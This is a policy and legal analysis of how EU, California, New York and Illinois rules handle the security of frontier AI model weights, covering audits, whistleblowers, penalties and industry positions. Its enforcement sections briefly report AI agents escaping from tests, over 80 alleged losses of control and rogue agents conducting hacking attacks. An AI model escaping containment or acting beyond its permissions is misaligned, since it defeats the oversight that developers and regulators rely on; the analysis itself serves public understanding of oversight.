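Signatories must update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one within a month. They must also update it when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, and the Code gives near misses as an example. It is disputed whether a theft with no known harm is a "serious incident". A company that decided it was not, and so filed no incident report, would probably still have to update its Model Report, though without the five-day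 deadline.

The main weakness of the Model Report is that the company writes it. Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. But a signatory that had no outside review does not have to explain why. The Code is stricter about tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, where a signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify that choice. The AI Office can use its enforcement powers to demand more information once it knows what to ask for.

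### How signatories test their own defences

Appendix 4.5 of the Code lists seven measures for checking that a company's security meets its Goal. The first is regular review by independent outsiders, but its objective applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and each company is the first to judge whether its own expertise is adequate. The developers with the most valuable models probably have the best security teams, so they can most easily claim to need no outside review.

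Expertise does not make a reviewer independent. An excellent engineer may still overlook a flaw in a system she designed, or hesitate to tell her managers that it failed. The Code is more lenient here than RAND's scale, which it otherwise resembles, because RAND includes outside reviews at SL2, its second-lowest level. Internal auditors can partly make up for this. One way to satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility is to have someone such as a head of internal audit report to the board on whether risk controls are adequate.

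The second measure is frequent red-teaming, in which a team simulates an attack on the company's network or buildings. Reaching the weights shows that the defences failed, but failing to reach them is much weaker evidence that the defences work, because real attackers may have far more time. The minimum Security Goal assumes an attack by about ten professionals working for several months. If they worked for six months, they would put in roughly 260 person-weeks, whereas three testers working for two weeks would put in six, or about 2% as much. The Code does not specify how large or how long these exercises should be.

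Companies must also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. These cover only "public-facing endpoints", such as the interface customers use, so they test one route to the weights but not the storage itself. Outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties are required only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", which gives companies more room to limit them.

To guard against insiders, Signatories must carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which Appendix 4.5 does not explain. A company might have someone pose as a competitor and offer an engineer money for a file. Signatories must also give outsiders, such as a researcher who finds a leaked copy of a model, a secure way to report security problems.

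The last two measures are meant to catch real attacks. A company must install software that looks for suspicious behaviour on its devices, its networks or both, and have a security team respond to the alerts. The software can miss a careful intruder, but its records may help investigators work out who copied the weights.

The Model Report has to describe these measures, but Measure 7.3 does not expressly require the company to report their results. A company could write that it simulates attacks every quarter without mentioning that the attackers reached the weights in three of the last four simulations. The company would find it hard to explain honestly how defences that failed this often meet the Security Goal, so the AI Office has good grounds to ask for the results.

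### California's whistleblowers

SB 53 makes no official responsible for checking whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use of models, and the Attorney General can sue, but neither routinely inspects a developer's systems. The state is therefore likely to depend on employees for evidence that a security promise is false.

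The act's special protection is for a "covered employee", whose job must involve the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices an unprotected copy of the weights may not qualify, and a contractor probably doesn't, because the definition in AGORA's copy refers only to employees. Employees outside the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

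A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not see that report.

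If a company punishes a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. The remedies include court orders and lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden on the company gives employees strong protection because employers can usually find some other reason for dismissing someone.

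Whistleblower protection still depends on what the company promised. An employee who finds an unencrypted copy of the weights can report a violation of SB 53 if the company promised encryption in its framework. If the framework doesn't mention encryption, the employee has to rely on the act's other ground, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. A vague framework therefore makes it harder for the state to sue and riskier for an employee to come forward.

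### California's new laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may audit AI companies. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The article's headline is misleading because it implies that the laws make audits mandatory.

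From 1 January 2029, Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for what is being audited, so a former head of security could not audit the system she ran six months ago.

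The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organisations". Sen. McNerney's office announced its signing, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq reports that an audit can help reduce developers' legal liability for harm caused by AI, which gives them some reason to use these organisations.

Both laws could improve the quality of audits under SB 53, but they do not change what an auditor would check. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a compliance audit would mostly compare the company's practice with its own framework.

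California may go further. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed an order that brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI laws. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. Auditors working on site could check access records and stored copies of the weights. But according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and much of this will therefore depend on his successor.

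### New York's office

Large frontier developers must pay the direct and indirect costs of the office in New York's Department of Financial Services that implements the RAISE Act, in proportionate shares. The act does not specify how to calculate each share. If the office used the money to hire security specialists, it could scrutinise frameworks more closely than an agency that only collects them.

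Its first source of information is the disclosure statement that each large developer must file. The required items cover ownership and contacts but not security.

The office could also ask developers whether they keep a list of every copy of their weights and when they last checked it. The New York State Senate's text of the act requires each statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause expressly lets the office add reporting requirements by rule. A company might object to extra questions in the statement because the act lists only ownership and contact details for it, but it would have more trouble objecting to a formal rule.

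Even then, the office would mostly rely on companies' own written accounts. The act does not expressly give the office power to inspect a developer's systems, and it has no whistleblower chapter to encourage employees to correct a false answer.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill containing the requirement, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

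The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's wording on weight security, but the duty to publish and follow a framework starts only on 1 January 2028. It also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the injury test for stolen weights. Once a developer reasonably believes such an incident has occurred, it has 72 hours to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

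The act's whistleblower rules are also close to California's. Its anonymous reporting process, with monthly and quarterly updates, is nearly the same as the one SB 53 already requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as going beyond California's. One difference is that employees in Illinois may also report to the emergency management agency.

The audit requirement starts on the same day as the framework duty or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Each year the company must hire a third party to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The auditor could therefore read security promises that are redacted in the public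 version and ask for evidence that the company kept them.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. Illinois does not expressly bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, whereas California's AB 1405 will. A consultancy that designed a developer's security system might therefore be able to audit it under the Illinois act, although the act's requirement that auditors follow generally accepted standards may rule this out.

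An auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". This is an odd requirement for checking weight security, because someone who can test whether a model will help build a weapon may know little about encryption keys or network monitoring. A sensible developer would choose a firm with both kinds of expertise, but the act does not clearly require it.

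The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds, such as cybersecurity. Officials could therefore learn that the auditor found a material problem with access controls but not what the problem was.

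Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the act as a move from transparency toward outside verification. The act does move in that direction, but the auditor verifies only compliance, not whether the security is good enough. If a company's framework commits it only to limiting access to authorised staff, and it has authorised 500 people, the auditor can confirm that all 500 have permission. The report's recommendations are supposed to concern how the company can comply better, so the auditor has no clear duty to advise authorising fewer people.

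### One missing copy

Suppose a developer's internal registry lists 400 copies of its weights but omits one that a research team made last year and left on a server nobody now uses. A thief could obtain the weights by stealing that copy alone. To show how these checks differ, the table compares who might find out about the unlisted copy.

| Who checks | What they normally see | How they could learn of the missing copy |
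|---|---|---|
| AI Office | A statement that the company has a registry, or what it uses instead | An attached outside review, or a request for evidence |
| Simulated attackers under the Code | The company's live systems | By finding the server during a test |
| California's Attorney General | The published framework | A report from an employee, or an investigation |
| New York's office | The published framework and the disclosure statement | A new reporting rule, if the company answers accurately |
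| Illinois auditor | The full framework and supporting records | By comparing the registry with the company's storage, if the framework promises a registry |

The Illinois auditor is best placed to find the copy during routine work, but only if the developer has promised to keep a registry. OpenAI's published list of controls does not include one. EU signatories are supposed to have a registry or an equivalent, so the AI Office at least has a reason to ask about it.

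An auditor who picks 50 entries from the registry and confirms that each copy is where it should be will never find a copy that the registry omits. To find one, the auditor has to search the company's storage. If the company has 10,000 storage devices and one of them holds an unregistered copy, inspecting 500 at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. An automated search of every device would be far better, although it would miss a server that is switched off or disconnected. Illinois gives auditors access to "materials", which may not include the right to run such a search themselves, so they may have to ask the developer to run it while they watch.

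After finding the copy, the auditor would still have to decide whether its absence from the registry was a material deviation. The number of missing entries would be the wrong measure, because a registry is meant to account for every copy and the missing one contains the whole model. A company could still argue that it had "substantially complied" because only one entry out of 401 was missing.

### Protecting the reports

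Detailed security reports can help attackers. A Model Report lists a company's defences, names the attackers they should stop and identifies the standard controls that the company does not use. An attached review might describe flaws that the company has not fixed. The AI Office will hold such reports from several developers, so an intelligence service that broke into its files could learn about all of those developers' security at once.

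How much a report would help an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Good encryption still works when an attacker knows about it, because the attacker also needs the key. The transfer speed that triggers an alarm is more sensitive. Measure 7.3 asks only for a description of each measure, so a company can probably leave out such figures. But the Code expects more detail where the risk is greater, so the most detailed reports should be about the models most worth stealing.

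The Code protects reported information mainly through confidentiality under Article 78 of the AI Act and the option of sending reports through a "sufficiently secure channel" chosen by the AI Office. Article 78 also requires authorities to protect the information with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code does not set a Security Goal for the Office, even though the Office may hold information that the strongest states would want.

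Under Illinois law, the most sensitive material normally stays with the developer. A company may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or remove documents, and the state normally receives only the redacted report. Any unredacted reports or audit papers that reach officials are exempt from public-records requests. Keeping material with the developer leaves less for a hacker to steal from the government, but officials have to rely more on the auditor's judgement. A ban on note-taking could also make a complicated security audit much harder to do well.

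The AI Office could adopt part of this approach by reading ordinary descriptions in its own files and inspecting alarm settings or unfixed flaws at the company. The Code arguably allows this, because it requires signatories to give the Office "access" to the Model Report.

California's new rules, by contrast, will require registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an audit firm with several AI clients could build up a valuable collection of security findings. If one audit served both states, a developer's ban under Illinois law on removing documents could conflict with the auditor's duty under California's rules to keep them. The auditor might be able to satisfy both by storing the sensitive records at the developer's site, if California accepts that as keeping them.

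## Penalties and enforcement so far

In California, a large developer that breaks its own security plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026 it used its new powers to ask leading developers how they prevent the theft of their models. No authority appears to have penalised anyone yet for poor weight security.

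### What a breach can cost

California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), covers a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a banned false statement. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so someone injured in an attack that used stolen weights would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

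SB 53's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. California might still act against them under its general unfair competition law, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. That law could also matter for large developers, because SB 53's clause provides only for monetary penalties, not orders to fix weak security.

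The table shows what the maximums would mean for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission, by its own decision |
| Who can be penalised | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |
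| At $20 billion turnover | 0.005% of turnover | 0.005%, then 0.015% | $600 million |

A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million every 11 days. California's $1 million cap is only 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest company it covers, one with revenue just above $500 million. New York's 2025 text would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March 2026 amendment cut the maximums to a tenth of those amounts.

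Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum EU fine for Alphabet at more than EUR 9 billion and notes that the EU's privacy and online platform rules allow larger percentages. The EUR 15 million alternative sets the maximum for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of EUR 50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

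A penalty's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low when few outsiders can see how a company stores its weights. Suppose better protection would cost $20 million and the state has a 10% chance of discovering that the developer broke its promise to provide it. The expected penalty for a single violation at California's maximum is $100,000, so the developer saves money by breaking the promise. At the EU maximum, with the same chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $60 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so both expected penalties would be lower in practice.

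That calculation leaves out the other consequences of losing a case. A judgment that a company broke its published security promises would help anyone suing it over the resulting harm, and might drive away customers. For the richest developers, these risks are probably better reasons to comply with SB 53 than the penalty.

### Counting violations

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. In the earlier example, a careful developer promised to give 20 people access to its weights but gave it to 35. If the mistake lasted 90 days, a court could count one broken promise, 15 unauthorised people or 90 days of non-compliance, making the maximum penalty $1 million, $15 million or $90 million. Counting each extra person on each day would produce 1,350 violations and a maximum of $1.35 billion, more than twice what the EU could fine a company with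 $20 billion in turnover.

A court is unlikely to count each day of non-compliance as a separate violation. The clause penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which seems to describe one failure however long it lasts, and legislators who want daily penalties usually specify them. But treating the whole framework as a single commitment would also be odd, because a company that broke every commitment in it would risk no larger a penalty than one that broke only one. Counting each broken commitment as one violation seems the most natural compromise. The 15 extra people would affect the severity of the violation, and therefore the size of the penalty, but not the number of violations.

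One theft could involve several violations. An employee acting alone might copy the weights despite a two-person rule. The company might then claim publicly that it had followed the rule, fail to report an injury caused with the stolen copy, and never publish a change it had made to its framework. In California, these four violations would carry a maximum penalty of $4 million.

In New York, the total would depend on what counts as a later violation. If the second, third and fourth violations all count, the maximum is $10 million. If a violation counts only when a court has already penalised the company for an earlier one, the maximum is $4 million. The second reading gives a company a chance to correct its conduct before the higher rate applies, but a company that has committed three different violations over a year would have a weak case for that chance.

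### What an EU fine attaches to

*The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm commentary in Mondaq, explains that the Commission may impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act. A signatory that departs from the Code has not necessarily breached the Act. If its registry omits one copy of the weights, for example, the Commission would have to show that the company's cybersecurity was inadequate under Article 55(1)(d). That would be easy if the unlisted copy was unencrypted on an internet-connected server, but much harder if it was encrypted on a disk in a locked room.

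Signing a code of practice can affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the company made under a code. This was presumably meant to reward companies for signing, but it could also increase the fine for a signatory that knew what adequate protection involved, promised to provide it and didn't.

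A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information from the Commission or answering it inaccurately. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at the same 3% or EUR 15 million, while Lawfare gives 1% or EUR 7.5 million. Mondaq's figure fits Article 101 as adopted in 2024, which sets a single ceiling for failures to answer and breaches of the Act.

The Commission's power to fine companies for false answers may turn out to be more useful for protecting weights than its power to fine them for inadequate security. Adequacy is a matter of judgement, and the company's engineers will know more about it than the officials, but whether an answer was true is a simple question of fact. If a company wrote that 20 people had access and the real number was 35, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without proving that 35 was too many, as long as the company had been at least negligent.

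### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start informally. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice, and it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. In outline, a case would go through these steps:

1. The Office discusses the problem with the company.
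2. It sends a formal request for information under Article 91, which must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn of possible fines.
3. If the answers are insufficient, it demands access to the model and evaluates it under Article 92.
4. It requires the company to reduce the risk.
5. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or has the company withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company before the last step of enforcement, but it must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

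These powers are better suited to finding dangerous capabilities in a model than weak security around it. Testing a model can reveal whether it will help someone build a weapon, but not how many employees can copy it. The Office could argue that an evaluation covers how the company stores the model, because evaluations can be used to check compliance with the Act. Mondaq describes express powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, not to the model itself.

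Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, the Commission may have to evaluate a model before it can order the developer to, say, cut the number of people with access to the weights. The article lets the Commission directly require measures to comply with the Act's rules on documentation and copyright, but that provision does not mention Article 55, which covers cybersecurity. For systemic risks, the Commission can require mitigation once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

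Taking a model off the EU market would not affect a copy that someone had already stolen, and the original would still be on the developer's servers, perhaps in the United States. The measure is useful as a threat, because a company that would lose its European customers has a strong reason to fix its security first.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, explained their purpose in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know whether companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all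 how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models. It also asked about outside testing and how companies monitored models after release.

Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the questions about theft. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests on safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions went only to some developers, including makers of the "most advanced" models, while the group of more than 30 had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, which supports her account. The number of companies asked about weight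 security was therefore probably well below 30.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that requests about general-purpose models are binding under Article 91, whereas companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system. Euractiv reported that a company risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission has asked again, so the first request may have little force on its own. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises companies to have people ready to check their answers for accuracy, because failing to answer properly may trigger enforcement.

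Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but in October she told dpa's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She did not say which questions the Chinese companies received. Any that had already published their models' weights would have nothing left to protect from theft, so their questions were more likely about copyright.

By November the Office was analysing the replies and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Office asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that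 companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

That is a discouraging sign for weight security, because a theft of weights does not even leave an outside victim who can complain.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

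The case would concern escaped agents, but it could also affect when the duty to secure weights begins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources acknowledged that the Act exempts research, but suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a court accepted that theory, it would be easier to argue that the duty to secure a model also applies before its release. If the court applied the research exemption instead, companies that haven't signed the Code could keep relying on that exemption until launch.

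The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, with support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. According to Mätzler, the office has since opened a whistleblower channel, so an employee who knows of an unprotected copy of a model's weights can now report it to the office as well as to authorities in California. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), though these would be more useful for studying a model's capabilities than its developer's security.

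The Commission has shown that it will fine a large American company. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of EUR 890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. A first fine over weight security would be harder to impose, because the Commission would have to define "adequate" and defend that definition in court.

### Investigations by American states

California has gone furthest among the states, though it has not clearly relied on SB 53. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. It refers to the AI industry's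 compliance with "California laws" but does not mention SB 53.

Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

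The subpoena matters for SB 53 even if Bonta never mentions the act. He can use a subpoena to demand the unredacted framework and records of who copied the weights and when, and he could sue if the records did not match the framework.

In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing. SB 53 does not penalise a loss of control as such. If each of those events had also broken a promise in OpenAI's framework, and a court counted each violation separately, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be a little over $80 million.

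Other states have no frontier AI law of this kind in force and have used other powers:

- Delaware, which approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure in 2025, has served its own investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported.
- Florida's Attorney General has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware.
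- Iowa leads a group of 15 states seeking information about the Hugging Face attack, as Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported. The same article describes a federal inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission into the dangers that AI companies' products pose to consumers.

Florida has asked for a court order to halt OpenAI's work on frontier models, which would cost the company far more than any plausible number of SB 53's $1 million penalties. Florida made this request without having passed a law like SB 53, and it is unclear whether a court will grant it. These cases put pressure on developers to control their agents, and some of the resulting changes, such as tighter permissions, would also make weights harder to steal.

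### Federal preemption

The US government could take these powers away from the states in court or through Congress. For the court route, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force and the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered most burdensome. Commerce had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

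SB 53 may be open to challenge on free speech grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the rule forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

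The argument is much weaker for the item on weights, because describing how a company encrypts a file is closer to a factual statement about its business than to an opinion on a political dispute. Weight security could still suffer if a court blocked the framework requirement as a whole, because the developer would then have no required plan to follow and could not be penalized for breaking one. A law that only ordered companies to encrypt their weights would avoid this problem, because it would not require them to publish anything.

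The order's other main theory is that state AI laws interfere with commerce between the states. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were outside the state. New York's act is a little safer from this challenge than California's SB 53 because it covers only models with a link to the state. SB 53 has no such limit, but several of the main developers have their headquarters in California.

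Congress could override the state laws more reliably. The clause limiting state laws, as originally written in the House's FRONTIER Act, would probably have overridden the duty to publish a framework, because that looks like a transparency duty. But a state law that required particular controls on weights, without requiring publication, might have survived. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed federal minimum would leave in place more protective state laws of either kind.

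The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. The same applies to two bills mentioned in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Their titles suggest that they aim to stop dangerous systems rather than protect weights from theft. Bonta told TheWrap that state enforcement could work alongside federal legislation. That would be true if the federal law set minimum requirements and let states go further, but not if it displaced SB 53.

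Export controls are the closest the federal government has come to imposing its own duty to secure weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and attached security conditions to some of the data centres that would hold them. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have let the government directly influence how some developers stored their weights abroad, which neither state law does even for weights stored in the United States.

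## How AI companies have responded

Most leading American developers have signed the EU Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic now support SB 53. But companies have rarely mentioned weights when explaining their positions, so their support for each measure as a whole is weak evidence of what they think about its security duty.

### Who signed the EU Code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the Code (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 companies when the Commission first announced the signatories in August 2025, and the Commission does not explain the difference. The total is a poor guide to weight security because many of the smaller signatories probably do not make models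 advanced enough for the security chapter to apply.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. His objection did not single out weight security. At the time, Meta published the weights of its main models, so Commitment 6 would have required it to protect them only until publication. The Act's own cybersecurity duty still applies to Meta.

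xAI objected to the rest of the Code. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it said that it supported AI safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach. It therefore accepted the security commitment without commenting on it specifically.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories, though this does not show that they refused to sign. They publish the weights of many of their models, so signing would have added little to their security duties.

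Companies that signed the GPAI Code of Practice had practical reasons to do so. The European Commission promised signatories more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they followed the Code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

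OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral signed even though it and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission declined. Signing therefore mostly shows that a company preferred the Code to proving compliance by itself, not that it supported the Act.

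### Positions on SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among SB 53's registered supporters. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed SB 1047, but did not say whether those mandates included SB 1047's cybersecurity requirement. The letter discusses frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers but does not mention weights.

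OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to instead treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025).

The letter mentions neither SB 53 nor weight security, but the proposal could have weakened California's control over both. A developer that chose the Code would have promised the EU to protect its weights, and California would probably have had no requirement of its own to enforce. A developer that chose a federal agreement might have promised nothing about weights. The agreement OpenAI cited, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was for testing models' capabilities. SB 53 as passed lets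 federal rules replace only its incident reporting requirements.

OpenAI and Meta both welcomed the act after Newsom signed it, but their remarks, reported by Fortune (2025), did not concern weights. OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step".

Accounts differ on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill beforehand. GovTech listed them among its most vocal opponents, while *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), said that neither had opposed it publicly. Both accounts could be partly right, because Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that critics were objecting mostly in Senator Wiener's office.

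Trade associations were more openly hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Tech Policy Press reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later called for a veto, and that some of the major developers were members of such groups. A developer could therefore sound fairly positive about the bill while its trade association tried to stop it, although membership does not prove that the developer agreed with the association.

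The letter from the three groups seeking changes does not ask legislators to remove the item on weight security. Some of its other requests would still have affected that duty:

- The groups wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. This could have extended the security duty to small laboratories.
- They wanted to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. Read broadly, this might have excused a developer from reporting injuries caused by a stolen model that the thief had altered.
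- They wanted more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The legislature kept the deadline but lets developers amend their reports.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, praised provisions in SB 53 that took account of startups. But in remarks quoted by GovTech, he said the bill's "biggest danger" was that it set a precedent for states to lead AI regulation, which could leave startups with 50 sets of rules.

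### New York and Illinois

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported but does not specify a version. He wrote in September 2026, when the amended text was already law, so his statement is not evidence that OpenAI would have accepted the 2025 text. That earlier text might have required OpenAI to report a theft of weights before anyone was hurt.

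Lehane also lists Illinois's SB 315, and OpenAI's support for this bill is more informative. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. A year later, OpenAI was supporting SB 315, which requires annual audits. The company still prefers that the federal government require independent technical assessments, because federal policymakers could set consistent rules for assessors and their access to sensitive information.

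### What industry asked for and what changed

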